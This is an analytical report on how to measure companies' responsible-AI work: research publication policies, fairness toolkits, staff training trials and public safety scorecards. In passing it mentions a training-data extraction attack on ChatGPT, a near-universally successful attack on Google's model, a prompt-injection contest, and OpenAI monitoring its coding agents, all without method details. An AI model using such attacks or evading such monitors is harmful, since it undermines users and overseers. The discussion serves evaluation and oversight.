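Companies sometimes have good reasons to delay a paper or leave part of it out. In 2023, a team led by DeepMind researchers found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT. According to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*, they told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after OpenAI had issued a patch. The 90-day delay protected users, and the public still learned of the finding. A company that studies whether a model can help someone make a weapon may have to withhold the dangerous answers permanently, but it can usually publish the success rate.

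Commercial secrecy is easy to understand but harder to defend on safety grounds. Google published the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez and Mora connect this history with Google's later caution.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Strauss and colleagues cite this report in their study of falling paper counts. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals to publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind would not release comparisons that made Gemini look bad, and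 had blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile.

*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind acknowledged its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research with academics. The company defended the new rules as a balance between its commitment to advancing research and its competitive interests. Shi and colleagues' paper, published the following month, supports the company to some extent, since it includes an attack that nearly always worked on Google's newest model. But one such paper can't show how many others the reviewers stopped.

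Publication rules matter more for safety research than their effect on the number of papers suggests. Suppose a laboratory tests ten safeguards, finds that four fail, and publishes only the six successes. Every paper could be sound and the count correct, but readers would think that the laboratory's safeguards always work. An embargo on a faster training method mostly hurts competitors, but if DeepMind held back evidence that a safeguard fails, customers would go on relying on that safeguard.

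Outsiders could learn about missing papers from the scientists who wrote them, but staff may not feel free to talk. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reported in November that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legal restrictions on what they could say. The dispute concerns contract clauses that ban criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*. Google says it does not apply the ban to former employees and has removed or changed it for new hires. The researchers want the old contracts changed as well.

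### What everyone else gains

Other people can check and use published research, whatever the company's motive for publishing it. Microsoft may have wanted good publicity for spotlighting, but because it published the method, a competitor could test it and warn others about its limits. Microsoft also ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to get past defences against prompt injection, and released the resulting collection of over 370,000 prompts, which any developer can use to test a product.

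Company researchers can also publish findings that are awkward for their own industry. Desai and colleagues cast doubt on a bias score that AI companies regularly advertise, and they released the data so that others could test more benchmarks. Three of the 11 researchers work at Microsoft Research, and Desai did part of the work there as an intern.

The benefits of a company's published safety research may go mostly to other companies' customers, which is a reason to value its papers separately from the safety of its own models. A company's models can also benefit from outside research. To teach Gemini 2.5 to respond to attacks, Google generated many of the training answers using the written warning, a defence that Shi and colleagues credit to an outside author. That author's work helped make a Google model safer but would not add to a count of Google's papers.

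## Responsible-AI toolkits: use, and effect on the systems built

Product teams rarely work directly from research papers. They are more likely to use a toolkit, a package of code or instructions that lets an ordinary engineer apply published methods. Much of the research on whether toolkits improve systems concerns fairness toolkits, which check whether a model treats some groups worse than others.

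### What a fairness toolkit contains

Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 are two of the best-known fairness toolkits, and both are free. Microsoft researchers started Fairlearn, and an open-source community now maintains it. Both toolkits contain metrics that measure how unequally a model or its training data treats different groups, and mitigation algorithms that try to reduce the inequality. Some of these algorithms change the data before training, for example by giving more weight to certain past cases. Others change the training itself or adjust the model's decisions afterwards.

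*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Fairness 360 as having more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms, so a company could count it as one tool or as 80. IBM recommends it only for problems in which a model allocates something or assesses a risk and the groups to protect are clearly defined. Fairlearn covers similar decisions, as well as products that work less well for some groups, as a speech recogniser might for people with certain accents.

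### How a model can pass and still be wrong

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and a model approves 60 from A and 45 from B. One common metric divides the lower approval rate by the higher:

45% ÷ 60% = 0.75.

The usual pass mark is 0.8, which comes from US guidelines on hiring issued in 1978, so the model fails. Suppose also that everyone it approved was qualified, and that its only mistakes were to refuse five qualified people in B. The lender could reach the pass mark in several ways:

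| Change | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Qualified people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Approve 3 unqualified people in B | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Refuse 4 qualified people in A | 56 | 45 | 0.80 | 9 |
| Approve the 5 qualified people in B | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 0 |

All three changes turn a fail into a pass, but only the last corrects the error. Refusing four qualified people in A helps nobody. Approving three unqualified people gives loans to people who may be unable to repay them, and the same five qualified people still don't get loans.

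A second metric, the share of qualified people approved in each group, would detect one of the bad fixes. That share is 100 per cent in A (60 of 60) and 90 per cent in B (45 of 50), and approving three unqualified people leaves the gap at 10 percentage points. But refusing four qualified people in A shrinks the gap to about 3 points, so the worst change in the table looks like an improvement by this metric. The lender would also need to know who was qualified, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

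IBM's documentation warns that its metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness, but other toolkits are less careful. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found one that promises to rate a model as fair if it passes every metric. Another, Audit-AI, takes its definition of fairness from US hiring guidelines and does not address whether it suits other countries or other decisions.

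### Eleven people try the toolkits

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues ran the first study that watched practitioners use fairness toolkits on an actual task. They recruited people who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used such a toolkit. Forty-one responded and eleven completed the study. The participants first built a model to decide which pupils needed extra tutoring, using data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. Then, in an hour-long interview, they spent about half an hour exploring two toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, while thinking aloud, and chose one to apply to their model.

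Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such features. This often fails because a model can pick up the same information from correlated features, and none of the seven considered this.

Of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. Categories may still suit a tutoring decision well. When writing code, most participants copied examples from the documentation, and only one tried to work out how the choice of metric or sensitive features would affect the pupils.

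The participants were using the software for the first time, so the study is a poor guide to what an experienced team could do. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have built a fairer or less fair model without a toolkit. The interview was probably not the only reason they hurried, since 14 of 24 respondents to an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work.

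The toolkits seemed useful for teaching and persuasion. Of 39 survey respondents, 32 said they would probably explore one to learn about fairness concepts. Several interview participants thought Fairlearn's charts would help them explain a problem to colleagues who don't write code.

### More use since 2023

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Before 2022, practitioners in these studies knew little about fairness toolkits. Since 2023, more practitioners have reported using toolkits to audit products and adapting the code to their own needs. They praise the toolkits for saving them from having to build everything from scratch.

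The review also reports encouraging findings about other kinds of tool. In a 2023 study by Yildirim and colleagues, practitioners said that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a design guide, had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked. Madaio and colleagues found in 2024 that data scientists and product managers were rewriting fairness checklists to fit their daily work, whereas earlier studies had found that few people used such checklists.

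These findings are encouraging, but most are practitioners' own accounts. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. More than 120 reported that staff lacked the expertise or training for the work. In one of these, by Balayn and colleagues (2023), many practitioners ran all the metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

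The review left out papers that tested an algorithm without involving practitioners. Such papers are useful for showing whether a mitigation algorithm improves a metric on a particular dataset, but two of the changes to the loan model would also improve the metric. Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI. A toolkit for yes-or-no decisions offers little help to a team whose chatbot invents facts or manipulates its users' emotions.

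Greater use is not evidence that a toolkit works. In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) analysed 181 survey responses from people with programming experience to find out why they adopt fairness toolkits. The main reasons were habit and the expectation that the toolkit would perform well. That expectation may be wrong, so people could also adopt an ineffective toolkit that has a good reputation.

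Voria and colleagues write that fairness toolkits "have proven effective in mitigating bias", but the two studies they cite are weak evidence for this. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues' study of the eleven practitioners did not measure whether anybody's model became fairer. Lee and Singh used focus groups, interviews and a survey to compare what toolkits offered with what practitioners needed.

### Who has the time and authority?

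Suppose an engineer runs Fairlearn on a loan model four days before launch and finds a disparity between groups. The toolkit has worked as intended, but fixing the model now depends on whether she can persuade someone to delay the launch.

Wong and colleagues found that toolkits mostly ignore this problem. They studied 27 toolkits, chosen from 57 they found in 2021. Technology companies had helped to produce 16 of the 27. The toolkits tended to assume a technically trained user with the power to change a design. Deon, an ethics checklist, is for developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". The design firm IDEO recommends in a set of cards that any team member should be able to call for a pause, but only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, helped workers organise to gain that kind of power. Many also included instructions to consult the people a system might harm,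 but gave little guidance on how to find or involve them.

The problem has continued since the toolkits of 2021. In more than 120 of the studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners interviewed by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said unreasonable deadlines had limited them to superficial checks for bias.

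Some teams got more support when customers asked for it or a regulation required it. That suggests a toolkit may work well at one company and badly at another for reasons that have little to do with its code. An evaluation at a single company, with volunteers who already care about fairness, could easily overestimate how well the toolkit will work elsewhere.

### What evaluators have tested

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, looked at how researchers and developers evaluate these tools. They searched in late 2022 and found 243 candidates. After removing those that were unavailable, irrelevant, too abstract to use directly or not tools, they had 145. From these they chose 27 tools, discussed in 37 publications, to cover a wide range of types, creators and stages of development. Ten were software toolkits, and the rest included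 workshop guides and templates for documenting data or models. Because they chose the tools for variety, their results don't give reliable percentages for all responsible-AI tools.

Berman and colleagues distinguish usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (whether using it causes the intended change in a real setting). Most of the evaluations concerned usability, though they don't give an exact number. At least 15 of the 37 publications used workshops, interviews, surveys or similar research with participants, according to their list of methods. Others relied on worked examples, case studies or the developers' own experience.

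Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and that number flatters the field:

- one studied the "initial effectiveness" of a workshop guide in a classroom;
- one did the same for another workshop guide in a series of pilot workshops;
- one argued that a workshop guide's effectiveness would give it a social impact; and
- one pointed out that measures of usability only partly capture what makes a project succeed.

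Two of the 37 tested what their authors called effectiveness, and both tested workshop guides. Berman and colleagues describe no evaluation that measured whether a tool made released AI systems less harmful. Companies may have measured this without publishing the results, but a customer or regulator choosing a tool could not use them.

A usability test can also mislead, because some tools are meant to make people stop and reconsider a design, and a tool that does this is hard to fit smoothly into a busy engineer's day. One of the 37 publications compared an automated tool with an interactive one and concluded that automation saved time but might leave users with less understanding.

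### A better test

Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators begin with a theory of change, a series of claims about how a tool is meant to work. For a template for documenting datasets, the theory is that if dataset creators record the important features of their data and engineers read that record before choosing data, the engineers will train models only on suitable data. Evaluators can test each claim separately, and might find that people fill in the template conscientiously but nobody reads it.

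The researchers also want measures of both how teams work and what they build, comparisons with teams without the tool, and studies at several companies. They suggest that people affected by a system should help decide what counts as success.

A company could test a fairness toolkit by giving it to 20 randomly chosen teams now and to 20 others in six months. Before the second group gets the toolkit, independent testers could examine both groups' models without knowing which teams had used it. If the first group's models refused fewer qualified people, the toolkit would be the likely cause, provided that the teams hadn't shared it.

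Trials are hard to run because software changes during them, teams reorganise, and researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Berman and colleagues argue that schools are unstable too, as pupils change classes and governments change policies, yet education researchers still run trials. The US Department of Education has a What Works Clearinghouse to assess the quality of such studies. Responsible AI has no equivalent, and progress has been slow. A later review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), repeats the complaint that empirically proven methods are lacking. Only two of 161 studies were controlled experiments, which supports the complaint.

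### Tools with faulty methods

An untested tool can do harm. In *Risky Analysis*, a report from the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) studied tools that governments and international organisations publish for assessing AI, including questionnaires, scoring systems and software. They warn that an ineffective tool can create a false sense of confidence.

The Forum reviewed 18 tools and found "faulty fixes" in 38 per cent, or about seven, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. These tools lacked the quality checks usual for software or included measurement methods already shown to be unsuitable outside their original use. Some of the tools and techniques came from Microsoft, IBM and Google, which also build many of the systems that the tools measure.

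Kaye and Dixon call such uses "off-label", the term for prescribing a drug for a condition regulators have not approved it to treat. Applying the 0.8 threshold from American hiring to hospital treatment decisions would be a similar mistake. The arithmetic would be correct, but nobody would have shown that 0.8 separates fair from unfair treatment in hospitals.

The Forum studied a small set of tools from public bodies, so the 38 per cent is not a failure rate for companies' internal tools. It also doesn't mean that each of the seven tools caused harm. But publishing a faulty tool raises a tool count, and withdrawing it lowers the count. Kaye and Dixon recommend better documentation, independent review, rules against conflicts of interest, and regular checks of whether a tool does what its publisher intended.

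### What to publish with a tool count

Four further figures would make a count of tools much more informative. Here they are for one fairness toolkit at an invented company:

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Eligible projects that used the toolkit | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Faults found | 60 |
| Faults fixed before release | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Confirmed harms after release | 6 per million decisions with the toolkit, 9 without |

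The first figure needs a rule for which projects are eligible. Under IBM's advice, the company would count models for lending and hiring but not a translation app. Outsiders usually have to rely on signs of popularity. In 2022 AI Fairness 360 had 1,600 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a star takes one click and doesn't mean anyone used the software on a product. Even counting evidence this weak, Berman and colleagues found no sign of use for seven of the 27 tools they studied.

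The number of faults a toolkit finds is hard to interpret alone, because a count of 60 could mean that the toolkit is good or that the models are bad. The company could measure the toolkit's detection rate by planting faults in test models. If the toolkit caught 12 of 20 planted faults, the rate would be 60 per cent. The company could then estimate that its models had about 100 real faults, 40 of them still undiscovered, assuming that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

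A fault should count as fixed only if someone has checked that the underlying error is gone. Approving three unqualified people in group B would not count as a fix, even though the system would then pass the toolkit's test. The company should also say what happened to the other 15 faults. Its managers may have cancelled some of the affected projects, which would be a good result, or released them despite the faults.

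Harms after release matter most and are the hardest to compare. The company would have to look equally hard for harms in projects with and without the toolkit, and report how serious they were. It would also have to account for how projects came to use the toolkit, preferably by choosing at random which ones used it first. If it required the toolkit only for its riskiest projects, those projects might cause more harm than the rest even if the toolkit had prevented a lot of harm.

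## Staff training: hours, completion rates and changes in behaviour

A fairness toolkit depends on the judgement of whoever runs it, and companies try to improve that judgement with training. They usually report either how much training staff received (tens of thousands of hours at Amazon) or what share of them completed it (99 per cent at Microsoft). Professional training evaluators would not call either figure an effect of the training.

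### Kirkpatrick's four levels

The usual scheme for evaluating training comes from Don Kirkpatrick, who set it out in a series of articles that began in November 1959, according to *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009). The definitions in this table follow Businessballs' *Kirkpatrick Evaluation Method*. The examples are for an invented course that teaches engineers to report risky products.

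| Level | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | What trainees thought and felt about the training | Engineers say the course was relevant to their work |
| Learning | The increase in knowledge or capability | They recognise more of the risky products in a test |
| Behaviour | Whether trainees apply it in their jobs | They report more of the risky products they work on |
| Results | The effect on the business or its surroundings | Fewer harmful faults reach the public |

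Hours and completion rates don't measure any of the four levels in Kirkpatrick's model of training evaluation: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. If an engineer leaves a training video playing over lunch, dislikes what she sees of it and learns nothing, the company still records one hour and one completion.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. An engineer may know which products she should report but keep quiet because her manager wants to launch on Friday.

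### A trial with 19,789 employees

Phishing provides good evidence about behaviour because employers can directly measure how staff respond to it. A phishing email tricks the reader into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations, count the clicks, and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for one.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Over eight months in 2023, it sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month from a set of ten. In one group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page; in the other four, they saw a lesson. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or about that email.

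| Group | Average click rate | Lessons completed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.8% | – |
| Static, generic | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| Static, about the email | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Interactive, generic | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Interactive, about the email | 12.1% | 23.5% |

These click rates weight the ten emails equally. The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average, a difference too large to explain by chance but small in practice. If 1,000 people received an email, about 120 would click with training and 138 without it, and an attacker may need only one click.

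This is partly because few people took in much training. Only those who clicked got a lesson, typically about one employee in ten in any month, and over half of the lessons ended within ten seconds. The 1.7 points therefore measure the effect of running the programme, which is what an employer pays for. Someone who studied a lesson carefully may have gained more.

### The format that fewest people finished

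The four training formats performed almost identically overall. They differed only among employees who finished a lesson. Those who completed an interactive lesson later had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking than those who were given one but did not complete it. Employees who completed a static lesson showed no such benefit.

Careful people may be more likely both to finish a lesson and to avoid suspicious links, so the 19 per cent could overstate the lesson's effect. Ho and colleagues reply that people who finished the static lessons should then have clicked less too, but they did not. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing an interactive lesson may be a stronger sign of a careful person. An employee had to answer every question to finish one, but only had to scroll to finish a static lesson.

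The completion rate was a poor guide to which format to use. The generic static page had the highest rate and the generic interactive exercise had the lowest, probably because the page was easier to get through. A manager who chose by completion rate would have picked the static page, which had no measurable effect on the people who completed it.

The medical centre also required a yearly online security course, which is closer to Microsoft's compulsory course than a pop-up lesson is. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The comparison included no group that had never taken the course, so it could not rule out a small, permanent benefit. But earlier studies found that security knowledge fades within about five months, and if this course's benefit had faded in the same way, recent trainees should have clicked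 less often.

### Other trials, and how far they apply to AI

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied about 14,000 employees over 15 months. Those who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who did not. Letting staff report suspicious emails did work, because a few alert people could protect everyone else.

A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), was more favourable, finding a small improvement. However, according to Ho and colleagues' summary, employees who received only an email warning of the consequences of failing again did just as well, so the benefit may have come mostly from the reminder.

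The best evidence for counting hours is a South Korean study of 7,089 organisations by Kweon and colleagues, cited by Ho and colleagues. Organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. But an organisation that takes training seriously may also buy better filters and hire more security staff, so the correlation doesn't show whether the training itself reduced incidents.

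The effects of training are probably a different size in responsible AI, because an employee deals with an email alone and in seconds, while a decision about a model can take weeks, involve a manager and a lawyer, and be constrained by a launch date. Training might help engineers more, because they have time to use what they learned, or less, because they cannot act on it alone.

Measuring the effect of a responsible-AI course also requires a comparison group. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on an email about an Outlook password and 30.8 per cent on one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email before a course and the Outlook email afterwards could report a 94 per cent fall in clicks even if the course had taught staff nothing. Similarly, engineers might raise more concerns after a responsible-AI course only because their company's products were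 riskier that year.

### What ethics training does to engineers' decisions

There is much less evidence about ethics training for engineers, and most of it covers only reaction or learning. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (2020) describes a doctoral programme that taught students to think about ethics at every stage of their research. The students' reflections were encouraging, but the paper concludes that "we will have to wait and see" whether they become responsible researchers. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 small groups discussed the ethics of technology design with AI agents. Participants became more sensitive to ethical issues, and improved more at noticing them than at reasoning about the consequences of a design.

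To measure behaviour, researchers usually have to watch people work or examine what they produce, but few do. Of the 161 studies of industry practice that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only three used contextual inquiry, which means observing and questioning people as they work.

For their 2018 paper *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The instruction had no observed effect on participants' answers.

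It Will Never Work in Theory's *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022) highlights a more hopeful result from the same data. Participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already have cared more about ethics.

The most useful experiment examined what engineers built. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths ability from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers randomly gave them one of four starting points:

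- training data from an unrepresentative sample of people;
- the same flawed data, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- the same flawed data and reminder, with a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for such samples; or
- representative data.

They then compared each algorithm's predictions for 20,000 other people with those people's real test results.

Flawed data caused most of the bias, meaning the tendency to misjudge people in a consistent direction. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

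A company would count everyone who received the paper as trained. Cowgill and colleagues' results suggest that it should instead find out how many understood and used it, although those who did may have been better programmers anyway. A few pages of reading is also much less than a proper course. Still, a company choosing between paying for another course and paying for better data might do more good with the data. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it.

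### Engineers who think the course is for someone else

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules. In the project meetings they attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One team filled in its risk-assessment templates after the work was finished, solely to show clients that it had complied.

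The researchers thought these engineers needed motivation more than further instructions, so they used a language model to write surprising stories about the kind of product each engineer worked on. In one, a system for scheduling lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until a disabled employee is trapped for hours.

Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on 29 practitioners, who looked for possible harms in their own projects. On average, those who read the surprising stories spent 16.6 minutes on the task and found 2.3 harms, compared with 8.3 minutes and 1.3 harms for those who read ordinary ones. The paper's introduction describes the difference in time as "10 times more", but the average time was double.

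People who find a harm in a study session may not go on to fix it at work. Nahar and colleagues sent participants a survey two months later asking whether they had changed anything in their projects. Most studies of training omit this step. They caution that even this follow-up cannot establish a lasting effect.

### What American prosecutors ask

When US prosecutors investigate a company for a crime, the quality of its compliance programme can affect whether they charge it and how large a penalty they seek. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions that they may ask. Several concern training:

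- Has the company tailored training to employees in high-risk and control roles?
- How did it decide who needed training, and on what subjects?
- Did employees engage with the session and learn the material?
- What did the company do about those who failed the test?
- Has it evaluated how far the training affects behaviour or operations?

A company cannot answer any of these questions with a 99 per cent completion rate. The 2024 guidance also covers how a company trains employees to use new technologies such as AI, and whether it checks that employees know about its misconduct hotline and feel comfortable using it.

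The department's 2024 guidance is meant to help prosecutors deal with crimes, and it does not set a standard that every company must meet. A chatbot that gives worse medical advice to some patients could do a lot of harm without anyone committing a crime. In its 2026 enforcement policy, the department still expects companies to have effective, risk-based compliance programmes and to keep business records, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

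### The EU's duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act places a duty concerning "AI literacy" on organisations of any size that provide AI systems or use them in their work, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

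The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. An amendment weakened this requirement. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the new text, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

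In the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators justified the weaker duty by saying that a strict one would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular. This is a fair concern for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but the weaker duty also applies to the largest AI developers.

In Kirkpatrick's terms, the old wording was about learning, since it referred to a level that staff should reach. It was never a guarantee and did not require exams, as CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* explains, but a regulator could ask whether staff knew enough. The new wording is about what the organisation provides, so a company whose staff learned little from a course can more easily argue that it complied. The strength of that argument may depend on the practical examples that the European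 Commission must now publish and on recommendations from the EU's AI Board, which must include common objectives.

### Why keep records?

In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to record the content and duration of their training and who took part. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives, and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

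Companies will probably prefer the first part of this advice to the second, because if half the engineers fail a test, the record of their results could help someone sue the company. If a regulator accepts an attendance list, the company has little reason to run a test. The Justice Department's questions give it some reason, because a company that never checked can't answer them well.

Even so, records are valuable to an investigator. Suppose that a bank's loan model wrongly refuses older applicants and nobody sent it for review, although the bank's rules required it. The training records might show one of three things:

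- The lead engineer took a course on the rule in March and correctly answered a test question about loans. Ignorance is then an unlikely explanation, and the investigator should ask about deadlines and managers.
- The bank never assigned her the course, which points to a failure in how it chose people for training.
- Most engineers got the loan question wrong, and the bank left the course unchanged. Its managers then had evidence that the training was failing and did nothing.

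The dates, content and test answers are what help here. The total number of hours would not help the investigator distinguish between these explanations.

### Figures a company could publish

A company could test a course with the same kind of staggered random trial as a toolkit, training half of its product teams in January and the rest in July. It could then publish figures like these, from an invented company with 100 projects in each half:

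| January to June | Trained in January | Not yet trained |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who passed a test in June | 80% | 55% |
| Managers who passed | 50% | 48% |
| Concerns raised | 40 | 25 |
| Concerns that reviewers confirmed | 28 | 15 |
| Serious faults caught at the design stage | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

The engineers learned a good deal, but the managers, who decide when to launch, learned almost nothing. The test results are separate for each role because an overall pass rate would hide this serious problem.

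The increase in concerns is good news here, because random selection makes it unlikely that the trained teams had much riskier projects. The company should also publish how many concerns reviewers confirmed, particularly if it rewards staff for speaking up, because rewarding every concern would encourage trivial ones.

A team that catches a fault at the design stage can fix it before it harms anyone. To calculate the share of serious faults caught at this stage, the company needs to count all the serious faults it finds, including those found after release, and search equally hard in both halves. With only 30 faults in each half, the difference between 18 and 12 could be chance, so the company would need to combine results from several rounds of training before claiming an improvement.

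The company could also occasionally give teams a realistic product proposal with a serious flaw and count how many report it, as in the phishing trials. This would measure behaviour directly and at the same difficulty each year. Ho and colleagues note that phishing exercises can stress employees, so the company should tell staff that such tests happen and keep the results out of their performance reviews.

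## Public scorecards: how outsiders grade companies from published evidence

Few companies publish figures like these, so outsiders judge responsible-AI programmes from whatever is public. Some use scorecards, which rate several companies on the same indicators. Two of the most detailed are the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score how much companies disclose.

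A company chooses what goes into its own tally but not the questions on a scorecard, though it may still avoid being scored. Of the three companies with their own tallies, Google is in both scorecards, Amazon is only in the transparency index and Microsoft is in neither. Microsoft declined the transparency researchers' invitation to take part.

### How the AI Safety Index works

For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, mainly for the capability of their models, and gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Most of the evidence came from public documents, such as safety frameworks, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblowing and outside testing, and five answered it.

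Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

Within a domain, the experts could weight the indicators as they liked. Existential safety, for example, has four indicators. Suppose a company deserves an A (4 points) for its safety research, a B (3) for supporting outside researchers, a C (2) for monitoring its own use of its models, and an F (0) for its plan to keep future systems under control. An expert who weights these equally would give the company 2.25, a C. An expert who gives the plan 70 per cent of the weight, and the others 10 per cent each, would give it 0.9,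 a D−.

The second expert may well be right, because research can't make up for having no plan. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts all thought a company was mediocre or disagreed sharply.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 46 |
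| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0 |

The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its grade table but a C+ in the text. The C fits the institute's scale better, since a C+ is worth 2.3 points and OpenAI scored 2.28. The institute evidently rounds down, since it gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B− (2.7). OpenAI's grade therefore fell from the C+ it had in the previous edition.

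Rounding also affects one of the institute's main findings, that three companies failed. If the institute had rounded each score to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would have received a D− and only Mistral would have failed. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letter grades.

### Forty-six papers and a D+

The existential-safety domain covers how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The institute's count of safety papers is one of its four indicators. Anthropic, with 46 papers, and OpenAI, with 28, both received a D+, while Google DeepMind, with 40, received a D.

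The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their stronger records of research and of support for outside researchers. All six companies with nine papers or fewer received an F. But Anthropic had 18 more papers than OpenAI and received the same grade, and Google DeepMind had 12 more than OpenAI and received a lower one.

One reason is that the reviewers also looked for a plan. On the institute's grading scale, a C requires at least a basic strategy, and an A requires quantitative safeguards. The institute found no explicit strategy at any of the three for controlling such advanced systems, and no public quantitative safety plan at any of the nine. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability because "detection is not prevention", an objection that publishing more interpretability papers would not by itself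 answer.

A paper count would miss some of the other evidence. OpenAI has described a system that uses one of its models to monitor the company's internal coding agents and alert staff to suspicious actions. In its first safety framework, Google DeepMind promised to pause development in some circumstances. In the second version, it said only that its response "may involve" a pause, and it dropped the commitment from the latest versions.

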